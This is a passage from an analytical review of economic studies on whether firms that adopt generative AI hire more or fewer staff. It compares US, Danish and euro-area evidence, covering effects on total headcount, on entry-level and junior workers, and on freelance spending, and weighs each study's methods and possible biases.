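It is less certain that AI replaced the work. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT, though he adds that the later fall was much larger and lasted. The way he chose the groups could also exaggerate the fall. He describes the most reliant firms as spending at least 75% of their budget on freelance marketplaces, while Ramp's customers as a whole spent well under 1%. A firm may reach that share during one big project, and the share would then drop when the project ended, with or without AI.

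The 3-cent figure also leaves out some of the cost of using AI. Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, because he could not reliably separate AI from other purchases at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He also could not observe all the extra spending on computing or on engineers hired to build AI systems, who would add to a firm's headcount.

Firms could well replace freelancers and hire employees at the same time. Many freelance contracts cover a single task, such as a translation or a logo. If AI can do that task, an employee can usually move to other duties at the firm, but a freelancer has none. In the terms of Hampole and colleagues' model, AI affects all of the freelancer's job but only part of the employee's.

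A shift from freelancers to employees could produce the Ramp-Revelio result even if the number of people working did not rise. If a firm with 27 employees ends freelance contracts equal to three full-time jobs and hires three people instead, its headcount rises by 11% but it uses the same amount of labour. Revelio's figures include some contractors, but a freelancer with a dozen clients probably does not list each of them as an employer. Ramp records its customers' payments to freelancers, so Kharazian and colleagues could check whether freelance spending fell at the firms whose headcount rose.

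### Fewer hires at 58 companies that use Claude

Managers at some companies that use AI also say they need fewer employees. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the companies that had reduced hiring expected to grow without adding staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began to check documents against its approval rules.

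*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that nine of the companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. That fits Stevens's evidence that firms have used AI in place of freelancers. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

The interviews also contain signs of expansion. According to Huxiu, 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output, and 19% cut its costs. Faisal adds that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products and services or created new ones. Anthropic reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which fits the learning-curve explanation. Some companies moved people to work that models could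 not do, such as making strategic decisions.

A firm that says it is "hiring less because of AI" may still have more staff than it would without AI. One start-up said that it would need four times as many people if it had no AI. Suppose it has 25 employees, so it would need 100 to produce the same output by hand. It would probably never have found the money or the customers to employ that many. Without AI, it might have had 20 employees and produced much less. Its managers would credit AI with avoiding 75 hires, while a study comparing it with similar firms would find that AI had added five. Other cases are harder to reconcile with growth. If a company leaves a job unfilled after a resignation, its staff shrinks unless it hires elsewhere.

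Interviews like these can show how managers make decisions, including that some firms avoid layoffs by leaving vacancies open, which headcount data can't reveal. They are much weaker evidence of how common this is, because Anthropic chose the companies to cover a wide range of businesses, not to be representative, and all of them were its customers. Neely calls the result "a signal rather than a census". There was also no comparison group, so a manager who blamed AI for slow hiring may have been wrong, or may have preferred that explanation to weak sales.

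Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its product raises output and causes few layoffs, and managers may not want to describe layoffs to a supplier, even anonymously. The finding about reduced hiring is less flattering to Anthropic, which makes it somewhat more believable. It can also be true alongside the growth at heavy adopters in the Ramp-Revelio study. The 58 companies Anthropic studied included trucking firms and century-old manufacturers as well as start-ups, and many of them probably had less room to expand than a 27-person software company.

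## Do other studies of firms that adopt AI find the same?

Mostly they do not. Six other studies compare firms that use generative AI, or are well placed to use it, with other firms in the United States or Europe, and none found anything close to 10% more staff. Two found fewer staff, three found no detectable change in headcount, and one found that frequent users were slightly more likely to be hiring. The Danish results conflict most sharply with the US gains, which are at small firms, because small Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 ended up about 15% below their earlier growth path.

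Kharazian and colleagues cite Tania Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that firms that invested in AI before ChatGPT grew faster in both sales and employment. They measured investment by the share of a firm's workers with AI skills on their résumés. In those years, adopting AI largely meant hiring specialists to build models. A firm that buys a chatbot subscription doesn't need those specialists, so the older result is weak evidence about what happens when firms adopt AI now.

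### Small Danish firms fell behind their earlier growth

Statistics Denmark has asked firms about AI in its survey of IT use since 2022. Bonin and colleagues, economists at Denmark's central bank, used the answers to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. They linked the survey to a register of every wage payment in the country and tracked monthly employment to late 2025, measured in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). They compared these firms with others in the same narrowly defined industries that reported no AI use.

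Adopters were larger than non-adopters and employed more people in AI-exposed occupations, so the economists compared each firm's later employment with an extension of its own 2021 and 2022 trend. For example, a firm that grew by 10% a year before 2023 and began that year with 20 workers would have 24.2 workers two years later if it stayed on trend. If it actually had 22.7, it would be 6% below trend, even though it had grown by more than 13%. The study's estimate is the average shortfall at adopters minus the average shortfall at non-adopters.

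On this measure, adopters were 6% behind after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents, which fell 16 log points (about 15%) below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Adopters recruited fewer people but did not lay off more, and the number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell 28 log points (24%) below trend. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25% below trend at adopters, compared with 7% in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young, university-educated workers. Wages did not change.

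Large adopters also moved staff out of exposed occupations and into others, but their total headcount stayed on trend, so it didn't show the shift.

The result has held under some changes of method. In June the same economists presented an earlier version, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), at a Bank of England conference. They estimated the fall at about 8% over two years. When they reweighted the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size, wage bill, hours and pay before 2023, the estimate grew to about 14%, so adopters' larger size and higher pay do not seem to explain why they fell behind.

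The fitted trends are a more serious worry. Some firms hired unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic in 2021 and 2022. If future adopters had a bigger temporary boom than other firms, their fitted trends would be too steep, and they would seem to fall further behind every year because hiring had returned to normal. A shortfall of 11% by late 2025 amounts to about 4 percentage points of growth a year. If the boom had temporarily raised adopters' growth by that much relative to other firms, it would produce the whole shortfall even if AI had no effect.

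Two details fit this explanation. The gap widened in roughly a straight line, as it would if the trends were too steep, and it began to open in 2023, when many of these firms could have been using AI for a few months at most. The close match between adopters and non-adopters before 2023 is only weak evidence against the explanation, because fitting a trend to each firm's own past removes most of the differences that could have appeared. However, the June version, which used employment data from 2018 onwards, also found a fall. If its trends drew on all of those years, a short boom would have distorted them less.

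The concentration in exposed occupations is what one would expect if AI had replaced recruits. But it is less convincing as evidence because programmers and similar workers were also in unusually high demand in 2021.

Bonin and colleagues write that a firm's AI use and its employment are probably both parts of a wider strategy, and they do not claim that AI caused the fall. The bank's governor, Signe Krogstrup, went further, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026): "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark." The finding also depends heavily on the use of monthly data. When the economists repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, they got a range of roughly −8% to +5%, which includes no change.

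### Another Danish study found no change

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, also used Danish wage records and found no effect. They surveyed workers in 11 occupations in which AI chatbots seemed most useful, including software developers, accountants, journalists and office clerks. In the late 2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. They reported whether their employer encouraged chatbots, supplied its own version or offered training. The researchers compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

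Workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no difference in employment, total wages, or the mix of people they hired and lost. The estimates ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings and recorded hours by the end of 2024. Employment of early-career workers had fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but no more at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

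Encouragement from employers did change how people worked. At workplaces that combined it with training and a company chatbot, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 28% used one daily. At workplaces with some initiative of this kind, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. This may be why headcount did not change, since an employer whose staff fill the saved time with other work has no immediate reason to hire or to stop hiring.

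In the comparison workplaces, however, where employers did nothing, about 40% of workers had still used a chatbot at work and 7% did so daily. The study therefore compares more AI use with less, which would shrink any measured effect.

The two Danish studies' different end dates don't explain why their results differ. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024 and Bonin and colleagues' data run almost a year longer, but Bonin and colleagues already found a 6% shortfall in January 2025. Firm size might explain the difference. If most of the workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey had large employers, a fall confined to firms with fewer than 100 workers would hardly show up in their results. Another possible explanation is that only Bonin and colleagues subtracted a fitted trend.

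### When contract dates set the timing

All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that firms choose when to start using AI. Raymond and Dillon found a way to reduce the role of that choice. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and managing code. In January 2023, GitHub began selling these customers Copilot, an assistant that suggests and explains code.

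At a large company, the legal, security and purchasing departments all have to approve a tool like Copilot. These departments already met GitHub at scheduled contract reviews, so it was easy to add Copilot then. The companies had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale. If one bank had its review in March 2023 and a similar bank had its review in November, the first would on average adopt Copilot earlier, for a reason unrelated to its hiring plans.

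A year after their review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one. They also hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 14%). Departures did not change detectably. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower, which is not statistically significant but is about the decline expected from the drop in hiring. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so even a sizeable drop in hiring changes headcount slowly.

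The 7.6% is an average over all firms that had reached their review, and most of them did not buy Copilot because of it. To estimate the effect on those that did, the researchers divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption:

effect of adopting = change in log hiring / change in share adopting = −0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41

That is a 34% fall in monthly hiring. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29%, the paper's main result. Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty, and the interval for the 29% runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that hiring slowed after reviews is fairly good, but the size of the effect on firms that adopted Copilot is very uncertain.

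The same division, applied to technical headcount, gives a fall of about 8%, with a rough interval from −23% to +10%. Heavy US adopters in the Ramp-Revelio study had 7.3% more engineers, which is inside that range, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. "No effect on headcount" means that the data could not detect an effect within a year.

Contract reviews may coincide with annual budgets, when firms would change their hiring anyway, so Raymond and Dillon also looked at reviews held before Copilot existed. Hiring did not change after those reviews. They also found no fall in the hiring of accountants, which a general freeze should have reduced. These checks make the study the best evidence so far on cause and effect. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but a finding that Copilot reduces the hiring of young programmers does not obviously help Microsoft sell it.

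The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Among firms that adopted AI because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones showed no detectable change. The share of junior technical recruits going into code-heavy roles fell from 72% to 52%. Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. Those hired after a review had about 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher.

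This conflicts with the Ramp-Revelio study, in which heavy adopters had 6.3% more entry-level engineers. Both studies use Revelio's headcounts and the same definition of junior staff, so neither can explain the difference. But the firms are very different. On average, Raymond and Dillon's were 47 years old and had 8,284 employees. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller or younger firms might respond to cheaper software by producing more of it and hiring more engineers.

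#### How the choice of method changed the answer

Raymond and Dillon also ran the simpler comparisons that their method is meant to replace. They compared adopters with firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that technical hiring at adopters was 10.1% lower and technical headcount 6.7% higher. Neither figure is good evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs, because both mainly reflect an earlier hiring boom. Eventual adopters recruited heavily in 2021, which left them with more staff, and their hiring slowed sharply during 2022, before Copilot was on sale.

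The researchers list the Ramp-Revelio study among papers with conflicting results, and suggest that selection of this kind may explain some of the disagreement. The criticism applies most directly to the study's comparison with firms that never adopted AI. The study's preferred comparison is less vulnerable because its baseline is the month before adoption, which already includes people hired in 2021. But if a firm was still in the middle of a hiring surge when it bought AI, that could inflate the result.

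The 2021 boom is also relevant to the Danish result. The multinationals differ from small Danish businesses, but they show that firms that later adopted AI can have an unusual hiring surge in the years Bonin and colleagues used to fit their trends.

### European firms kept their staff

Two studies of firms across Europe found no job losses. The larger one, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026), used data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Because a firm's own circumstances can affect whether it adopts AI, the study predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate among comparable US firms. The idea is that a German parts maker's orders can't affect how many similar companies in Ohio use AI. The method fails if something else, such as a worldwide boom in one industry, drives both AI use among the US firms and growth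 at the European firm.

They found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% and also raised wages, with no adverse effect on employment. If employment stayed the same, total output must also have risen by about 4%, just enough to offset the labour saved. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, whereas the US hiring gains were at small ones.

The result most like Ramp's comes from the European Central Bank's blog. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a 2025 survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms. Two thirds said their employees used AI. Overall, these firms were no more likely to be adding or cutting staff than firms that did not use it. But firms that used AI significantly were about 4% more likely to be hiring. Small firms accounted for this difference, and there was none among large firms.

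The split between heavy and light users closely matches the Ramp-Revelio study. But the 4% is a much weaker result than it may look beside Ramp's 10%, because it measures the chance that a firm is adding staff, so a firm that hires one person counts the same as a firm that hires fifty.

Firms that used AI for research and innovation accounted for the growth in employment. Only 15% of AI users said they used it to reduce labour costs, and those firms were less likely to hire and more likely to lay people off.

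The survey compares different firms at about the same time and does not follow them from before they adopted AI, so growing firms may just be more inclined to adopt it. Lebastard and Sondermann adjust for size, age, country, sector, and recent changes in sales, profits and investment. Adjusting for sales may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may have caused some of the sales growth. They do not adjust for who finances the firm. In *Adopting and investing in AI* (2026), Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in the same survey that companies backed by venture capital adopt AI more often, and that AI users are more likely to expect higher sales. In the euro area, as in the United States, some of the firms that adopt AI were probably about to grow anyway.

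### US start-ups in exposed lines of work shrank slightly

The high-intensity group in the Ramp-Revelio study consists largely of small technology firms that pay well. The closest match to it is Gupta and colleagues' sample of 94,789 US start-ups, which were founded between 2018 and 2021 and had 11 workers on average. Gupta and colleagues gave each start-up an exposure score based on the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT's release, then compared the more exposed start-ups with the less exposed ones.

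Employment at exposed start-ups fell within two quarters and was still lower at the end of the data in 2025. The headline estimate of an 8% fall is for a start-up whose tasks are all exposed to AI. The average start-up's exposure score was 31%. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the average start-up lost about 2.5% of its staff compared with one with no exposed work, or roughly a quarter of one job. The difference between the average start-up and one with a fairly high score of 41% would be only 0.8%. The estimated effect is in the opposite direction from Ramp's, but it implies a very small loss for most start-ups.

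Most of the fall in headcount came from people leaving, whereas in Denmark and at the multinationals it came from slower hiring. Junior staff and people who carried out others' plans accounted for most of it, and the share of senior staff rose. Output did not fall with headcount. Exposed start-ups contributed more code on GitHub and became more likely to rank in the top quarter for sales. These firms did expand, but not enough to keep all their staff busy.

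Start-ups whose founders had coding experience or a background in computer science cut the most. This is some evidence against the view that firms which use AI well end up hiring, since such founders are presumably among the quickest to use coding tools. Start-ups with venture capital did not clearly differ from the others.

An exposure score does not show whether a start-up used AI, but exposed firms did begin to advertise more jobs involving generative AI, so exposure and use are at least related. A bigger concern is that technology firms were already cutting back when ChatGPT was released. Raymond and Dillon date the start of the decline in technical hiring to March 2022, when US interest rates had begun to rise, and start-ups with many programmers may have suffered most. But Gupta and colleagues still found a fall in employment when they left out technology industries, and again when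 they left out California and New York. Exposed start-ups had also shown no sign of falling behind before ChatGPT's release.

### Which differences could explain the conflict?

The table sets out the seven studies side by side.

| Study | Firms | Sign of AI use | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian and colleagues | US customers of Ramp; heavy adopters averaged 27 staff | Payments to AI vendors, top third per employee | Later heavy adopters | 10.2% more staff on average over two years |
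| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms | Survey answer: first use in 2023 | Non-users, after removing each firm's trend | 6% fewer staff after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces in 11 occupations | Employer encourages chatbots | Workplaces that do not | No change in employment |
| Raymond and Dillon | Multinationals averaging 8,284 staff | GitHub Copilot licences | Firms with later contract reviews | Technical hiring 7.6% lower, no detectable change in headcount |
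| Aldasoro and colleagues | Over 12,000 EU and US firms | Adoption predicted from US peers | Firms less likely to adopt | No loss of staff |
| Lebastard and Sondermann | About 5,000 euro-area firms | Significant use, by the firm's own account | Firms that do not use AI | About 4% more likely to add staff |
| Gupta and colleagues | US start-ups averaging 11 staff | Share of work AI could do | Less exposed start-ups | 8% fewer staff at full exposure |

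The results do not divide by country. In the United States, one study found more staff at firms that use AI and another found fewer. In Europe, small firms that use AI hire slightly more often, but Danish firms that use it fell behind. Danish employment law is not an obvious explanation, since Humlum and Vestergaard describe the costs of hiring and firing there as low and similar to those in the United States.

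**The period** does not explain the different results either. Many of the US firms in the 24-month estimate adopted AI in 2023, as the Danish firms did. After two years, the heavy US adopters were 57% ahead and the Danish adopters were about 6% behind.

**The comparison group and the fitted trends** explain some of the difference. Bonin and colleagues compared adopters with firms that did not use AI, and heavy US adopters had 12.6% more staff than such firms. The Danish method would also subtract earlier growth. Before adoption, the typical heavy US adopter was growing about 7 percentage points a year faster than the typical never-adopter. If the US average centres on about the eighth month after adoption, which is plausible given how the number of firms shrinks, that faster growth alone would have produced a gap of 4% or 5%. Subtracting it leaves 7% or 8%. This calculation is crude because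 it uses typical growth rates instead of averages, but it suggests that the Danish method would reduce the US gain without turning it into a loss. Kharazian and colleagues could do the calculation properly with data they already have.

**Intensity** of AI use explains more of the difference. The Danish survey counts a firm as an adopter if it says it uses AI, however little it uses or pays. Most such firms would presumably resemble Ramp's light adopters, or spend too little to count as adopters there. The headline figures also cover different periods. Ramp's is an average over two years, while the Danish 11% is measured at the end of almost three. A gap that widens steadily to 6% after two years averages about 3% over those years, which is within the margin of error for light US adopters. (They look better when compared with never-adopters, even after a similar allowance for earlier growth.)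 Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from comparing ordinary Danish users with a small group of unusually heavy American ones.

Studies may mean different things by "AI". *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found in Danish surveys that the kind of workforce that predicts adoption varies by AI technology. A start-up that buys model access to build a product and an office that drafts letters with a chatbot would both answer yes to a survey question about AI use. The euro-area results suggest that the distinction matters, because firms that used AI for innovation grew, while firms that used it to save labour did not.

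Among small Danish firms, the fastest-growing adopters did about as well as the fastest-growing non-adopters, while adopters with middling or slower growth did worse than their non-adopting counterparts. Ramp's heavy adopters were already growing quickly, so they probably resemble the fastest-growing Danish adopters. But those Danish firms did no better than similar non-adopters, so the resemblance does not explain the US gain.

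**Funding and timing** could explain the rest. The Danish firms in the June sample were 22 years old on average, and venture capital is probably much less common among them than among Ramp's adopters, a third of which had it. Three of the studies use a measure of AI that does not depend on when a firm decided to buy it: contract dates in one, US peers in another, and the jobs that start-ups had before ChatGPT in the third. None of the three found an increase in staff, as one would expect if some of the US gain comes from firms buying AI when they are about to expand.

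None of the three singles out small firms that spend heavily on AI, and heavy use may actually have a different effect, so this is not proof. A firm's choice of when to adopt AI can also make AI look bad. An established Danish firm that wants to hold down costs might introduce a chatbot and stop replacing people who leave. The data would show a firm that adopted AI and shrank, even if the chatbot had made no difference.

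## Are entry-level workers gaining or losing?

Entry-level workers gained at heavy adopters in the Ramp-Revelio study, but they became a slightly smaller share of staff at light adopters, which employ far more of them. Two other large US studies found that junior employment fell, one at firms that advertise for staff to introduce generative AI and the other in occupations exposed to AI. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies cover very different firms and "entry-level" can mean half of a firm's staff or only people in their early twenties.

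### About one extra junior at each heavy adopter

Heavy adopters' entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher, measured in the same way as the 10.2% gain in total headcount. Kharazian and colleagues also measured how the mix of junior and senior staff changed. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets are calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Heavy adopters | Light adopters |
|---|---|---|
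| Entry-level headcount | +12.0% (5.6% to 18.7%) | −1.7% (−5.1% to 1.8%) |
| Headcount above entry level | +7.7% (2.9% to 12.6%) | +0.4% (−2.7% to 3.6%) |
| Headcount of managers and above | +6.7% (2.6% to 11.0%) | +1.0% (−1.9% to 4.0%) |
| Entry-level share of staff | +1.15 points (0.01 to 2.28) | −0.52 points (−1.03 to −0.01) |
| Share of managers and above | −1.52 points (−2.73 to −0.31) | +0.66 points (0.13 to 1.18) |

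The average heavy adopter had 9.9 entry-level employees before it adopted AI, so a 12% gain is about 1.2 people. At a light adopter with the average of 193 employees, a shift of half a percentage point is about one job.

The changes in entry-level share at heavy and light adopters are each only just significant at the 5% level, so neither is convincing alone. But there is fairly good evidence that heavy adopters became more junior relative to light ones. The two groups' entry-level shares moved apart by 1.67 points, about 2.6 times the standard error of that difference if the errors are independent. For managers and above, the ratio is 3.2.

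The 12% figure also changes little with a different comparison group. Heavy adopters had 11.5% more entry-level staff than firms that never adopted AI. The authors flagged none of the 11 months before adoption in that comparison, whereas they had flagged eight for total headcount. In their preferred comparison, with later adopters, they flagged two months for entry-level headcount. The problem of firms buying AI just before they expand applies here too.

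Most press accounts reported the 12% gain at heavy adopters and left out the light adopters. Light adopters outnumber heavy ones by more than two to one and had an average of 100 entry-level workers each. Together they had roughly 397,000, 24 times as many as the heavy adopters. A 12% gain at the heavy adopters would be about 2,000 jobs, which a 0.5% fall at the light adopters would cancel. The estimate for light adopters is far too imprecise to rule out such a fall, so the study can't show whether adopters as a whole employed more entry-level workers or fewer.

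Most employers in this sample that use AI are light adopters, where the entry-level share fell. This weakens the paper's advice that young people should pick the employer that uses AI.

Kharazian and colleagues take the shift at heavy adopters as early evidence that these firms hire "different kinds of employees", but they do not establish why. Employers may want young people who are already good with AI, but the study has no information on applicants' AI skills to test this.

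Growth alone might explain the rise in heavy adopters' entry-level share. Before adoption, only 37% of their staff were entry-level, compared with 63% at firms that never adopted AI. A young software company often starts with its founders and a few experienced engineers, then adds junior salespeople and office staff once it has customers. Its junior share would rise as it grew, whether or not it used AI. The authors could test this by checking whether firms that grew as fast without AI changed in the same way.

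### Who counts as entry-level?

The two levels that count as entry-level in the study, which Revelio calls "entry" and "junior", cover 50.4% of staff at the average never-adopter. (The 63% above is higher because it pools all the firms' workers, which gives big employers more weight.)

There are too few new graduates to fill half of all jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of workers in the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. If the never-adopters have a similar age mix, that age group fills at most a fifth of their entry-level jobs. Older people in junior posts, such as a receptionist with fifteen years' experience, would hold most of the rest.

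A heavy adopter could therefore have 12% more entry-level staff without having hired a single new graduate. Sales and administration, where these firms gained most, both have many junior posts open to people with some experience. Heavy adopters also had more entry-level engineers, who are probably more likely to be recent graduates. But the paper does not report anyone's age or years since graduation. Many online profiles list a graduation year, so the authors could roughly count recent graduates.

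### The same workforce data, the opposite result

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, also used Revelio's data and counted the same two levels as junior. They found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI. The first version of their paper covered about 285,000 US firms, and the current one, from May 2026, covers 281,111 firms and about 65 million workers.

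They had no spending records, so they used job advertisements to identify adopters. They searched 199 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "prompt engineering" and found 603,152 that matched. They then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that sought someone to bring generative AI into a firm's work. One example in the first version was an advertisement from the network company Aryaka for a junior product manager with experience of writing prompts. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one advertisement of this kind.

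The 10,433 firms that met this test make up 3.7% of the sample but 16% of its employment, because they averaged 546 employees, compared with 108 at the other firms.

From 2015 to the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar trends at firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept rising along its earlier trend. The first version of the paper estimated the junior decline at 7.7%.

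Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which controls for anything that affects the whole workforce equally, such as a funding round that lifts all hiring. They again found a fall of about 9%. The decline was sharper for juniors in occupations more exposed to AI.

Most of the fall came from slower hiring. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if they had followed the trend at other firms. Departures of junior staff also slowed, by 1.1 a quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring drop as about 80% of the earlier average of 5.06 junior hires, but that average appears to include all firms, most of which are much smaller than the adopters. In the paper's first version, they reported that adopters had hired 17.45 juniors a quarter. The drop is about 23% of that figure, which is still large.

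#### Did the fall begin too early?

The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when very few of these firms had adopted AI by the study's measure. Roughly 500 firms, around 5% of the eventual adopters, had posted their first qualifying advertisement before 2023, at a rate of about 30 a month. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling junior jobs they expected AI to take over. That is possible, but something else may have affected the same kind of firm at the same time.

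They addressed this by lining firms up by the date of their first advertisement, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which the Ramp-Revelio study also uses. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the two years before the advertisement, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that the fall is connected to adoption, but it does not show that AI caused it, because a firm might advertise for an AI specialist as part of a plan to run with fewer staff.

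#### Why would firms want fewer juniors if AI helps juniors most?

In experiments, less experienced workers often gain the most from AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain how demand for them can fall anyway. Their model splits the change in junior work into three parts:

change in junior labour = − work on automated tasks + change in labour needed for the remaining junior tasks + work taken over from seniors

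Suppose an accounting firm has ten juniors who spend 30% of their time entering data. AI takes over the data entry, which leaves enough work for seven. It also makes juniors 20% more productive at the rest, so the firm needs only 5.8 of them (7/1.2). But AI lets juniors take over enough work from senior accountants to occupy one more person. The firm now needs 6.8 juniors instead of ten, even though each one is more productive.

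Tasks that AI can do became less common in job advertisements for junior roles at firms that adopted AI, though the decline was only marginally statistically significant. The researchers found no sign in the advertisements that senior tasks had moved into junior jobs.

The calculation assumes the firm's output does not change. The accounting firm could keep all ten juniors if it found about 46% more work (10/6.8). Hosseini and Lichtinger say their model leaves out this kind of growth, but Kharazian and colleagues think it happened at heavy adopters. So the two studies could describe the same forces at firms with different room to grow.

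#### What could explain the opposite results?

Both studies define junior staff the same way, so the definition can't explain why their results conflict. The choice of comparison group can't explain it either. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared adopters with firms that had not adopted AI, and in the Ramp-Revelio study even light adopters had 4.4% more entry-level staff than never-adopters, although the light adopters had been growing faster beforehand.

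Firm size is a more promising explanation. The adopters in the job-advertisement study are about twenty times as large as Ramp's heavy adopters and closer in size to its light adopters, for whom the preferred estimate of the change in entry-level headcount is −1.7%. If junior employment starts to fall two quarters after adoption and is 8% lower after eight quarters, the average fall over those two years is about 3%. That is within the light adopters' interval of −5.1% to 1.8%, so the two studies may not disagree about larger firms.

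The two studies also detect different kinds of adoption. A 27-person start-up whose engineers all use coding agents has little reason to advertise for someone to introduce AI. Ramp's records would show it as a heavy adopter, while Hosseini and Lichtinger would probably count it as a non-adopter, if it had filled the 20 new positions needed to enter their sample. They acknowledge missing such "silent" adoption, but their main result held when they added firms whose employees described this kind of AI work on their profiles.

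Firm size doesn't explain everything. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the jobs lost at small US start-ups exposed to AI were junior ones, and the multinationals Raymond and Dillon studied shifted towards experienced programmers. Ramp and Revelio could test the explanation directly by checking which firms in their study had posted the kind of job advertisements Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for, then comparing junior headcount under both definitions of AI adoption.

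### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* tracks occupations rather than firms that adopt AI. Its August 2026 revision uses ADP payroll records through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure score.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each had started with 100 workers, there would now be 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others:

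1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

The study's 19% shortfall reflects both an 11% fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs and growth in other jobs. Young people's total employment fell by only 1.9%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap between exposed and less exposed occupations.

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm, so they can't be combined with the 19% to show a trend.

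As in the job-advertisement study, slower hiring explains the gap. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did not leave their jobs more often than others. Young workers' employment also fell more steeply in occupations where people mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, and did not show the same decline where people mostly used Claude to help with their own work. This fits the idea that AI replaces some junior work, but the authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

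They also report two results that weaken it. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. The lower figure may be closer to the truth if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

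The gap also nearly disappears in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey run by the government. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. The evidence of a fall is therefore much stronger for office jobs in those industries than for young workers in general.

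Few firms in the ADP sample have fewer than ten employees, and the main sample includes only firms present throughout 2021 to 2026, so it excludes start-ups founded during that period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say some of the missing entry-level jobs may have moved to small, new businesses outside their data. Such jobs might be found at firms like the heavy adopters in the Ramp-Revelio study.

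### Did the slowdown begin before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that higher interest rates are a better explanation than AI. Both work at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion, but their main evidence is easy to check. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

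Iscenko and Curto Millet were responding to an earlier version of the *Canaries* paper. Almost half of the fall in employment it showed among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT Enterprise until that August. The two researchers find it implausible that companies had reorganised work around AI that early.

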